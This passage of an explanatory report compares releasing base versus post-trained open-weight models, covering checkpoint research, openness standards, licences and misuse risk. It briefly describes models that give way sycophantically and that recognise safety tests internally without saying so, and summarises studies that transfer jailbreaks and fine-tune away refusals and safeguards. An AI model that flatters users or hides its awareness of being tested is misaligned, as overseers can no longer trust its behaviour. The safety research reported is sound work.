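Fully open families are the best substitute. Ettinger and colleagues designed Olmo 3 so that researchers could trace a behaviour back through the stages to the training data, and all three studies of sycophancy and evaluation awareness above used it. Apertus provides a second case, with different data and a different order of post-training. Laubrock's experiments with German texts, for example, could trace a decline in Apertus 1.5 to SFT because its developers had published the checkpoints between stages. Marin is also fully open, so researchers can examine its base model's training data.

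Older and smaller bases from commercial developers offer more variety. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) used the seven- and eight-billion-parameter bases of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo 2, all from 2024. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 have newer bases of similar size. But commercial developers keep their training data private, so a researcher can find that a trait changed between the base and the finished model but can't search the data for the cause.

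Even a published base model may be the wrong checkpoint for a before-and-after comparison with an instruction-trained model. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) compared the weights of OLMo 2 checkpoints and found that the instruction-trained model closely resembled the last mid-training checkpoint but had almost no similarity to the base on the model's main download page. The researchers used the mid-training checkpoint for their comparison, which was possible only because Ai2 had published it.

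Intermediate checkpoints are good for following one model's training but can be misleading as stand-ins for finished runs on less data. *EvoLM* (2025) compared models trained on 20 and 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same points in a 160-billion-token run. The checkpoints did worse on general tests and on mathematics, probably because their learning rate had not yet fallen.

Researchers can also do the post-training themselves. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares how models refuse harmful requests with how they decline questions they don't know the answer to. Released models learn the two behaviors from different data and at different training stages, so internal differences between the behaviors may only reflect how each was taught. The researchers therefore trained their own versions under one protocol. Training on safety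 first badly reduced general ability, so they first taught the models to decline questions they didn't know the answer to.

### Several bases from the same data

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals, and safety researchers usually test jailbreaks on a single checkpoint. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the results carry over to another model made the same way.

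Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a public collection of base models with one billion parameters. It covers 25 data recipes, each a corpus with its own sources and filtering, and includes three pretraining runs of every recipe. The three runs differ only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. The researchers gave each of these 75 base models the same publicly available safety post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples. They then collected 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from each of the 150 resulting models.

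For every pair of models, they correlated the rates at which the two failed to refuse each prompt. Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of a rate, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. To correct for this, they calculated

corrected correlation = r / √(ρ₁ × ρ₂),

where r is the measured correlation and each ρ is a model's reliability, estimated from how well one half of its responses agrees with the other. The last column of the table covers prompts that got past one model at least nine times in ten, and gives how often they did the same to the other.

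| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Reliable jailbreaks that carry over |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Only the data recipe | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Repeating pretraining on the same data changed which jailbreaks worked almost as much as switching to different data did. The choice of data had a larger effect on how often a model failed overall, accounting for 49 percent of the variation between models, compared with 32 percent for the pretraining run. The automatic judge missed many refusals and so overstated the failure rates, but the authors' own labels for four of the models confirmed the difference between runs.

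Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run twice with the original seed, data and code on their own hardware. The correlation among the original and the two repeats was only 0.844, because tiny differences in how processors calculate add up during training. If larger models behave the same way, outsiders could not recreate a base model's weaknesses even with the developer's complete data and code, so they would need the weights.

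The study also shows that comparing pretraining data recipes using only one model each can be misleading. Such comparisons ranked two recipes' vulnerability in the wrong order 23.4 percent of the time, judged against the average of six models per recipe. Publishing Kimi K3's base model would not have made this experiment possible at K3's size, because it would supply only one training run.

### Ai2's "Beyond the model" releases

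In the week of 30 November 2026, Ai2 published four sets of models for researchers. The first, Olmicro, adds the most for work on base models. It includes 1,707 intermediate checkpoints and five base models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, all trained with one recipe. According to the Korean summary *Olmicro* (2026), Ai2 also released the optimizer states, the extra numbers that training software needs to resume a run from a checkpoint. With these, researchers can return to a chosen checkpoint, change the data and continue training.

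Olmicro is meant to replace Pythia, a 2023 collection of models that researchers used heavily to study memorisation and how abilities grow. Pythia's largest model has 12 billion parameters but does no better than guessing on MMLU and solves less than five percent of GSM8K, so it is of little use for studying reasoning. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* reports an average of 56.5 for the largest Olmicro model on its tests for base models, about the same as SmolLM3 3B, which was trained on more than twice as many tokens. The smallest Olmicro model takes about a day to pretrain on a single machine with eight processors, and the largest takes about a week on 16 such machines.

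RL applied directly to the largest Olmicro base model raised its MATH-500 score from 37.4 to 77.3 percent, according to oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026), a Japanese news summary. Unlike with Qwen2.5, anyone can search Olmicro's training data for leaked test problems. But Ai2 released the base models without its post-trained versions or post-training code, so Olmo 3 is the better choice for tracking a trait through post-training.

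The other three releases are finished systems. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* presents a 4-billion-parameter agent that searches for and summarises information, along with the simulated search environments used to train it. In Ai2's comparison, running searches locally cut their cost from $4,548 to $17.52, which should help university groups study reinforcement learning for agents. *Introducing MolmoWeb 2* (Wiggers, 2026) describes agents that operate websites, with weights and training data for models of up to 27 billion parameters. *Molmo 3* (Wiggers, 2026) presents vision-language models with open weights, data and code.

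### From a few billion parameters to trillions

The largest model in Huang and Cai's comparison of related models has 70 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 40 times as many. The gap is smaller if we count only active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token. Ling-2.5-1T has 63 billion active parameters and Inkling has 41 billion, about as many as the larger models in these studies. It isn't clear whether total or active parameters matter more for traits such as sycophancy.

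Several findings have held as models grew. At 70 billion parameters, Tülu 3's own preference-tuned checkpoint was still far better than a related model at identifying the questions on which the finished model gave way, with 90 percent of its picks correct compared with 50 percent of the related model's. Chang and colleagues found a similar gap between shared and separate pretraining runs at 150 million, 300 million and one billion parameters. A trend line through the four smaller Olmicro models predicted the largest one's average score to within 0.3 points, though the largest is only about twice the size of the next largest.

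*Ring-Zero* provides the most direct evidence at a trillion parameters, though that evidence is mixed. Tang and colleagues lacked the computing power to compare training methods at that size, so they compared them only on a base with 104 billion parameters. On that base, training collapsed when they removed the penalty for moving away from the starting model. They kept the penalty for the first stage of the trillion-parameter run, which stayed stable. Lessons about how to train thus still applied to a model about ten times larger.

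The results were less alike. After the first stage of RL, the smaller model solved 65.3 percent of AIME 2026 and the larger one solved 84.2 percent. Some of this gap may exist because the larger base model was better before RL. Tang and colleagues say the advantage widens on harder tests, but in their figures it ranges from 16 to 22 points and is smallest on the test where both models scored lowest. They also report that the trillion-parameter model began dividing its reasoning into labelled steps without being told to. If habits like this appear only in very large models, researchers who study only small base models will miss them.

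Evaluation awareness also developed differently in two sizes of Olmo 3. The share of answers showing any sign of it rose with SFT in both, to between three and four percent. It then stayed at about that level in the 7-billion-parameter model but reached 6.1 percent in the 32-billion-parameter model by the end of post-training. The loss of calibration described earlier also depended on size, and was smaller in the larger model of each family.

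Small base models therefore seem fairly reliable for identifying which stage of training produces a trait, but unreliable for predicting how strong the trait will be in a much larger model. Nobody has shown that they can identify even the stage for a model as large as Kimi K3. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, would allow a partial test because both its base and finished versions are public. A group with enough hardware could measure sycophancy or evaluation awareness in both versions, but would have no checkpoints from the training in between.

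### Research that needs only the finished model

Much useful research doesn't need a base model, and some of it needs the finished model that people use. To learn whether a safeguard survives fine-tuning, for example, a researcher has to test a model that has the safeguard. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in computing credits for such projects on open-weight models. Its suggested questions include when training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour elsewhere, and whether a harmful ability is absent or only suppressed. Researchers can work on both with Inkling's published weights.

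A finished model can also be a better starting point for RL than a base model. *PEARL* (2026) describes a system that turns problems stated in words into a form that optimisation software can solve. RL on the Qwen3 8B base was unstable and gave poor results, but starting from instruction-trained models worked well. The paper concludes that a base model would first need SFT to learn the required format.

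Heidari and colleagues ran their main experiment on six finished models from four families, with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In each model, the internal activations could be used to tell tests from real conversations better than chance. But this signal hardly predicted whether the model would mention being tested, with correlations always below 0.19, so safety testers who look only at what a model writes could miss that it has recognised a test. Heidari and colleagues needed the Olmo 3 base models only to find out where the signal came from.

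## Whether keeping the base back reduces misuse

If a developer publishes the finished weights, withholding the base model probably does little to prevent misuse. Anyone with those weights can train the refusals away, and the result is usually a more capable tool than the base. The evidence is indirect, because no published study seems to have compared what attackers achieve with a base model and with its finished version. Withholding the base could matter more if developers find post-training safeguards that survive further training.

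### The argument for withholding and the reply

According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, developers who publish any weights permanently lose the ability to watch for misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses appear, control who has access or withdraw the model. If they published a base model, they would lose this control over a model that hasn't been trained to refuse dangerous requests, though it may respond to them with rambling or useless text.

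One argument against withholding the base model is that refusals trained into published weights don't last. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards. People have already produced thousands of versions of open-weight text models with the safeguards disabled. Separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs don't solve the problem, since anyone running their own copy can leave them out. On this view, publishing the base as well saves an attacker one fairly easy step.

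A base model also has a serious disadvantage for an attacker, because someone must first turn it into a working assistant or agent. As described earlier, this increasingly takes specialist skill. A finished model can already plan, write code and use tools, so removing its refusals is less work than building those skills from a base model.

Refusals stop some people, particularly those with no technical skill. But such people would also struggle to get useful answers from a base model, and they can download a finished model that someone else has altered to remove its refusals. Withholding the base model is therefore unlikely to stop them.

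### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested what a determined attacker could do with the finished weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that recent open releases had been assessed mainly by how often the published model refused unsafe prompts, even though attackers can change the model. They considered an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

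The researchers then took the role of this attacker. They continued training a nearly final version of the larger gpt-oss, first to stop it refusing and then to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to almost zero, with no loss of general ability.

On one biology test, the published model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model scored higher than human experts. The published model already had some of this ability, hidden by its refusals, and the extra training added more. The altered model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

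The main closed model used for comparison was OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had rated below "High" capability, the level at which a model could, for example, give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the others. It did about as well as o3 on average on four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks.

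Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The altered gpt-oss generally scored highest in biology, by small margins. But on most biology tests, at least one of the other models came close to the unaltered gpt-oss. The other models had no comparable extra training, so they could probably be made more capable than their scores suggest.

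In cybersecurity, the additional training made no clear difference. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from the models' general weaknesses as agents, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches too soon.

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already openly available but would not advance it significantly. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the altered model did not reach High capability in either field.

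The study bears on whether withholding the gpt-oss base reduced misuse, although it did not test that base. OpenAI assumed attackers would remove the refusals from the finished weights it released, so its safety case did not depend on those refusals. An attacker starting from the base would have had to repeat much of OpenAI's reasoning and tool training to reach the study's starting point, the finished model.

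A base model could be more useful to an attacker who wants to add knowledge. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more pretraining, such as on material OpenAI had filtered out, might raise dangerous capabilities further than their RL did. Further pretraining usually starts from a base model, but Cursor continued pretraining from the finished Kimi K2.5.

The paper also warns against judging each release only by what it adds, because a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could eventually make a dangerous level of capability freely available. Likewise, if publishing the finished weights was unsafe, the fact that they are already public is not a good reason to publish the base model.

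### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place. A developer can instead try to prevent the model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Some models' training data included text on dual-use biology, which has both harmless and harmful applications, and others' did not.

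The filter used a list of key terms taken from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data. The stricter version of the filter removed all the others, which were 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents and 9.4 percent of those in a final, shorter training stage. In the other version, a small language model reviewed the suspect documents from the final stage and restored the harmless ones, so the filter removed only 5 percent of that stage's documents. Filtering took less than one percent as much computation as training the model.

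The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but not itself harmful. The filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered one, with no loss in unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on relevant biology text. The models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as the best post-training safeguards withstood.

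A filtered model could still use dangerous information in its prompt, and a model connected to a search engine can find such information itself. A post-training method called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, helped against this. But none of the defences withstood an attack that combined further training with documents in the prompt.

Even 10,000 steps may not be much of an obstacle. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, note that an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The 300 million tokens amount to about 0.05 percent of the original training data. Finding suitable text might be the real obstacle, but it isn't clear how hard that would be.

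The models were also small. At the size and amount of training the researchers chose, the unfiltered model answered half of the four-option WMDP-Bio questions correctly. A far more capable model might infer some of the missing facts.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. It filtered hazardous material from the pretraining data and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had not had this reduction. With refusals removed from both, the models did about equally well on biology. This shows that filtering can have no noticeable effect, but it doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, since a model can presumably learn much of a subject from half the documents about it. Casper and colleagues add that developers often don't publish how much they removed, which makes their filters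 hard to compare.

### Which safeguards the base shares

Filtering the pretraining data protects the base model as well as the finished one, because neither has learned the removed material. O'Brien and colleagues tested models without formal instruction training, so their results apply fairly directly to base models. Refusal training happens later and changes only the finished weights, so anyone with the base model has a copy without that safeguard.

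| Safeguard | Does the base have it? | What happens once weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered pretraining data | Yes | Can resist a good deal of further training, but a prompt can supply the missing facts |
| Refusal training | No | Further training removes it easily |
| Circuit breaking and similar methods | No | Outside testers have undone even the best within several hundred training steps |
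| Monitoring by a hosting service | No | Does not apply to people who run their own copy |

If a developer could use post-training to remove dangerous knowledge so thoroughly that attackers could not restore it, publishing the base model would undo that protection, because the base would still contain the knowledge. This is the best argument for withholding a base, but existing methods are too weak for it to make much difference. Thinking Machines listed safeguards that survive further training among the unsolved problems for which it offered research grants in August 2026.

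Even if filtering keeps dangerous skills out of a base model, post-training can add them. Moonshot AI describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 solved 33.3 percent of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while K3.1 Pro solved 81 percent.

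Moonshot had tried to limit this increase. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced the model's growing hacking skill to security material in its mid-training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open release but kept general coding tasks. A version trained with both solved 90.5 percent of the test. Removing them therefore prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, possibly because general programming skill is also useful for hacking.

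These figures suggest that a K3 base would be a much weaker hacking tool than the K3.1 Pro weights anyone can now download. An attacker could train the base further, but matching Moonshot's reinforcement learning would take a great deal of computing power, so the finished model is more dangerous to publish for this kind of misuse.

### Government tests of open-weight models

Government institutes have concentrated on cybersecurity and tested finished models. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares the model with GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity, and with the best American closed models.

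| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for developing exploits against 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws for which the model gained full control of what code runs | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone directs it to and gives it access. The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones because it had no active defenders and its designers had deliberately left a route open.

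K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. Similarly, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro rarely refused AISI's cybersecurity tasks. V4 Pro sometimes declined, mostly when asked to analyse compiled software, but not often enough to hold up the tests. If a finished model refuses this rarely, the lack of refusals in its base adds almost nothing to the risk.

These tests also require a model to follow a plan over many steps, run commands and recover from mistakes. Post-training develops these skills, and a base model would do badly without it. The scores therefore measure what attackers gain from the post-trained weights, and probably overstate what they could do with the base alone.

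In October, before K3.1 Pro came out, Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Defenders can use that time to prepare, but it ends when the developer publishes a finished model, even if the developer withholds the base.

A model some months behind the leading ones can still do damage. When programmers fix a security flaw in open-source software, the fix is often public before users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a finished model that anyone could download, turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

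AISI's next comparison, from December 2026, found that the gap had stayed roughly the same as open models became more capable. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports similar results for the two models on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, four to five months before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. K3.1 Pro reached this level without a public base, so withholding a base doesn't keep such abilities out of open releases.

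### How developers limit the risk of a release

Casper and colleagues sort technical safeguards for open-weight models into five groups: choosing training data, making models resist tampering, testing them after tampering, releasing them in stages and tracking copies after release. Withholding the base model is not one of the five. Developers' accounts of their safety measures also focus on testing and preparing the finished model.

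In the summer of 2026, after releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines Lab proposed in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that developers widen access in steps, with each step depending on evidence from the previous one. A developer might first let selected defenders use a hosted model, then offer monitored access to the public, and publish the weights last. Until the weights are public, customers could fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, and the developer could watch for misuse and cut off access.

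Inkling's developer had four outside organisations test the model. So that its assessment did not rely on refusals, it also trained versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests. These versions gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open-weight models. The developer concluded that releasing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

That conclusion makes it hard to explain withholding Inkling's base as a safety measure. If Inkling is safe enough to publish even with its refusals removed, a base that never had refusals probably is too, unless further pretraining could make it much more dangerous. The framework doesn't discuss the base, and a commercial reason seems more likely.

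Thinking Machines Lab staged the release of Inkling 2 Small, setting aside the week between the hosted launch and the planned release of the weights for outside safety testing. During that week, customers could fine-tune the model through Tinker but could not download the results. A week is enough time to find an obvious problem, and the company could still have delayed the release. But it is too little time for defenders to do much with early access.

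Meta relied more on post-training, giving Muse Spark Open additional safety training because it was publishing the weights. It reported strong safeguards in the categories it measured and said the model met the release thresholds in its policy on severe risks. Meta didn't mention a test with the safeguards removed in the announcement, but it promised a fuller report. The extra training should make the model refuse more harmful requests from ordinary users, but it gives little protection against someone willing to retrain the model.

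Moonshot based its decision on how K3.1 Pro compared with models already available. According to Maier, the company does not want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and it says that closed models released three or more months earlier are still better at hacking than K3.1 Pro. Moonshot adds that open weights also help defenders, for instance when they check old code rarely reviewed for security. But the companies that run those closed models can monitor users and cut off their access, so releasing similar abilities as open weights can add risk even when the abilities aren't new.

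A developer that is still worried about its base model could also release it in stages. Thinking Machines suggests giving approved safety researchers direct access to a model's internals before a wider release, and OpenAI once gave selected researchers access to gpt-4-base. Either arrangement would allow some research that requires a base model without making the weights public.

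## What counts as open

A developer can withhold the base model and still meet most definitions of open AI. Of the three best-known standards, only the European Open Source AI Index scores base weights separately. The Open Source Initiative gives intermediate checkpoints as an example of what a release might include, and the Model Openness Framework includes them only in its highest class. The biggest models of 2026 mostly fail to meet these standards for other reasons, such as restrictive licences and undisclosed training data.

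### Three standards compared

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), an American non-profit, has maintained the usual definition of open-source software since 1998. That definition assumes source code, which people write and can read and edit. Weights are produced by training and mean little to someone reading them, so in October 2024 the OSI published a separate Open Source AI Definition. It requires that anyone be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it.

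To let people modify the system, the developer must also supply the weights, the complete code for training and running it, and information about the training data. That information must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. Developers needn't hand over data they have no right to share, but they must describe where all the training data came from and how they selected and filtered it.

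A release with only post-trained weights can meet this definition. The OSI says the parameters might include checkpoints from key intermediate stages of training, but it does not require them. Outsiders could in principle use the code and data information to train a similar base model. For Olmo 3, that would mean repeating 47 days of work on 1,024 processors. Chang and colleagues' experiments suggest the copy would have different weaknesses from the original.

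The definition can be read more strictly, because it requires the "preferred form" for making modifications. The phrase comes from free-software licences, where it stops distributors from supplying only code that machines can run but people can't sensibly edit. Someone who wants to do their own post-training would prefer the base model, as the developer did. But someone who wants to adapt a working assistant would prefer the finished model, so the phrase doesn't settle which checkpoint a developer must release.

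The Model Openness Framework, which a group working with the Linux Foundation first published in 2024, sorts releases into three classes. Class III, the lowest, requires the architecture, the final weights and documentation, including a description of the data. Class II adds the code for training, evaluating and running the model. Class I adds the training data, a full research paper and intermediate checkpoints. Every required item must have an open licence. A developer that publishes the finished weights but withholds the base model can therefore reach Class II but not Class I, since the base model is an intermediate checkpoint.

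The European Open Source AI Index (OSAI Index) scores each model on 14 criteria and sets no pass mark. It has separate criteria for the weights of the base model and of the model that users interact with, and for the training data of each. A developer that withholds the base model therefore loses credit on one criterion.

However, where the distinction between base and finished model doesn't apply, the index copies the finished model's entries to the base model's. That makes sense for a system with only one stage of training, but it also creates a loophole that can benefit a developer that never identifies its base model. This may explain why the index mistakenly gives credit for the gpt-oss base weights.

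| | Open Source AI Definition | Model Openness Framework | OSAI Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Pass or fail | Class III, II or I | Scores on 14 criteria |
| Training data | Detailed description | Description in every class, the data itself in Class I | Scored for base and finished model |
| Training code | Required | Required from Class II | Scored |
| Base weights | Not strictly required | Needed for Class I | Scored |
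| Best result with finished weights only | Pass | Class II | No credit for base weights |

### Kimi K3 under each standard

Because of its licence, Kimi K3 doesn't meet the OSI's definition or even qualify for Class III of the Model Openness Framework. The licence requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, so not everyone can use the model without asking permission. On the OSAI Index's criteria, K3 would get credit for its finished weights but not for base weights, and it would lose credit because the OSI hasn't approved its licence. Kimi K2 also had a custom licence, but its base model was public.

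If Moonshot moved K3 to the MIT licence and uploaded nothing else, K3 could qualify for Class III, provided its documentation was complete. It would still fail the OSI's definition unless Moonshot also supplied complete training code and described its data well enough for others to rebuild the model. If Moonshot then uploaded the base, K3's index score would rise, but its class and OSI result would not change. Under two of the three standards, Moonshot therefore has almost no reason to publish the base unless it is also willing to publish its training data.

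### How much developers disclose about pretraining

Developers of leading open-weight models rarely meet the OSI's data requirement. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the data recipe the OSI asks for. Beside this result, Mozilla prints ten points from the OSI's older definition of open-source software, which don't mention training data, but the data requirement comes from the OSI's newer AI definition. This mismatch doesn't change the count, which covers only the releases Mozilla selected. Mozilla's introduction praises the Swiss consortium behind Apertus for publishing its weights, data and training code.

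A broader audit suggests disclosure has tended to get worse. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) scored 41 models or groups of models from 17 families on how well their developers documented pretraining. They used 24 yes-or-no indicators from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led assessment of AI developers. The indicators cover how developers obtained and processed their data, what the data contains, how much computing power they used, and whether test questions overlap with the training data.

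The 27 open-weight entries averaged 5.2 out of 24, and another 14, whose developers also published substantial training code and data resources, averaged 16.1. The highest score in the first group was 10, and the lowest in the second was 14. Some of this gap comes from the scoring itself, because publishing data and code earns a model points and also puts it in the second group.

Comparisons within families are more informative. Across 24 pairs of successive entries, the score fell in 11, rose in 6 and stayed level in 7.

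| Family | Scores in order of release | Change from first to last |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 10, 4, 7, 6 | −4 |
| DeepSeek | 6, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 | −3 |
| Llama | 10, 6, 8 | −2 |
| Phi | 5, 9, 7, 3 | −2 |
| K2 (from LLM360, unrelated to Kimi) | 17, 15 | −2 |
| Gemma | 5, 5, 4 | −1 |
| Qwen | 5, 3, 3, 5 | 0 |
| Marin | 16, 16 | 0 |
| Mistral | 1, 1, 3 | +2 |
| OLMo | 15, 17, 17 | +2 |

DeepSeek's decline in the audit matters most for the argument about base models. The company still publishes the base versions of its largest models, but its documentation of how it made them has met fewer and fewer of the audit's requirements.

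A total score can also stay the same while the disclosures behind it change. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 both scored 17, but Olmo 3 gained three indicators, including one for the mix of subjects in its data, and lost three, including one for the computing used in the final training run. Meta's first Llama report named its data sources and gave the proportion of training data drawn from each. Llama 3.1's report explained data processing in more detail than Llama 2's, but did not restore the list of sources.

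Absolute scores were low partly because the rules were strict. No entry got credit for disclosing the overlap between training data and tests, though some developers had measured it for particular benchmarks. Only two got credit for reporting the computing used in the final run, though others gave processor-hours without enough explanation. ChatGPT did the first round of scoring. Both authors then checked every entry, but the second author worked from existing scores, so some mistakes may have survived. Islam and Zaman judged the documents available at the time of the audit, so a lower score for a later model doesn't mean a developer withdrew anything it had published earlier.

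The audit measures only pretraining and generally leaves out instruction-tuned models unless their documentation describes a separate base release. It therefore can't show how developers that publish only a finished model compare with other developers.

### From MIT to revenue thresholds

The shortest licences are the most permissive. The MIT licence requires users only to keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 is similar but adds an explicit licence to the contributors' relevant patents.

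A model's licence terms can depend on where someone downloads it. Nvidia's *GLM-5.3 Flash*, a catalogue page for one of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 models, lists the MIT licence but puts downloads from the catalogue under Nvidia's Open Model Agreement.

MIT and Apache 2.0 are software licences, and lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights. The Linux Foundation's *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* (2025) argues that neither licence suits the way people build and share models. It introduces OpenMDW, a permissive licence that covers a model together with its data and documentation. Amazon, Meta, IBM and Microsoft helped develop it, and Nvidia has adopted version 1.1 for its open model families, according to Enterprise AI World's *The Linux Foundation Releases OpenMDW 1.1*. Amazon and Meta nonetheless wrote their own, more restrictive licences for Ergo and Muse Spark Open.

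Moonshot's terms have become stricter too. Kimi K2's modified MIT licence added one condition, which required very large products to display the model's name. Kimi K3's licence keeps that rule and adds another for hosting companies. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives Moonshot credit for consistently calling the model "open weight" rather than "open source".

The hosting rule in Moonshot AI's licence applies to any company that lets others run or fine-tune language models with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. If the company and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any 12 months, it needs a separate agreement before using K3 for any commercial purpose. The threshold counts all revenue, not only revenue from K3. Read literally, the rule applies even if the company doesn't host K3, so a cloud company above the threshold that already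 rents out other models would need Moonshot's permission to build K3 into its own products.

The licence exempts internal use and companies that use K3 through Moonshot's own products or certified hosting partners. Its definition of hosting also excludes products that use a model only inside particular features. A start-up that builds a coding assistant on K3 can therefore usually sell it without an agreement. It must display the name "Kimi K3" only if the product has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month. These conditions also apply to derivative works, so a company can't avoid them by fine-tuning the model.

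Interconnected, a different publication from Lambert's Interconnects, calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Moonshot probably intended this, since hosts of that size are the most able to take business from its own service.

Meta and Amazon chose the same figure. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) and *Amazon Ergo* (Cornelißen, 2026) describe the companies' terms.

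| Model | Licence | Companies that sell hosted access | Naming the model | Forbidden uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | MIT | No condition | Keep the copyright notice | None |
| Inkling | Apache 2.0 | No condition | Keep notices | None |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own | Agreement above $20 million a year | Only in very large products | Unlawful use |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta's own | Agreement above $20 million a year | "Built with" label on products | Include military and critical infrastructure |
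| Ergo | Amazon's own | Agreement above $20 million a year | No duty | A list that includes fraud and bypassing safeguards |

None of the last three would count as open source under the Open Source Initiative's rules for software, which say that a licence may not discriminate against groups of people or fields of activity. The hosting thresholds conflict with the rule about people, and Meta's ban on military use conflicts with the rule about activities. The Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* objected that Llama 2's licence restricted commercial use for some users and ruled out certain purposes. In August, however, Meta released the much smaller Muse Glimmer under a standard licence, Apache 2.0, according to Patience's *Meta Reopens Its Models* (2026).

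According to Cornelißen, Ergo's licence forbids using the model to reconstruct its training data or deliberately bypassing its safeguards. The first restriction could rule out some studies of how much copyrighted text the model has memorised, and the second could rule out tests like OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss. Versions of Ergo with the safeguards removed were circulating within a day of its release, so the ban on bypassing them may deter careful researchers more than attackers.

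Terms like this make withholding the base model more of a problem. Users who have only the finished model must undo part of its post-training to recover something like plain text continuation, and the licence may prohibit that.

### The European Union's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act puts four main duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 53 exempts open-source models from the documentation and information duties. The other two still apply, because open weights by themselves reveal little about the training data.

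To meet the EU's test, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution. It must also publish the parameters, including the weights, along with information about the architecture and how to use the model. It doesn't have to publish the training data or training code, so this test is much easier to pass than the OSI's.

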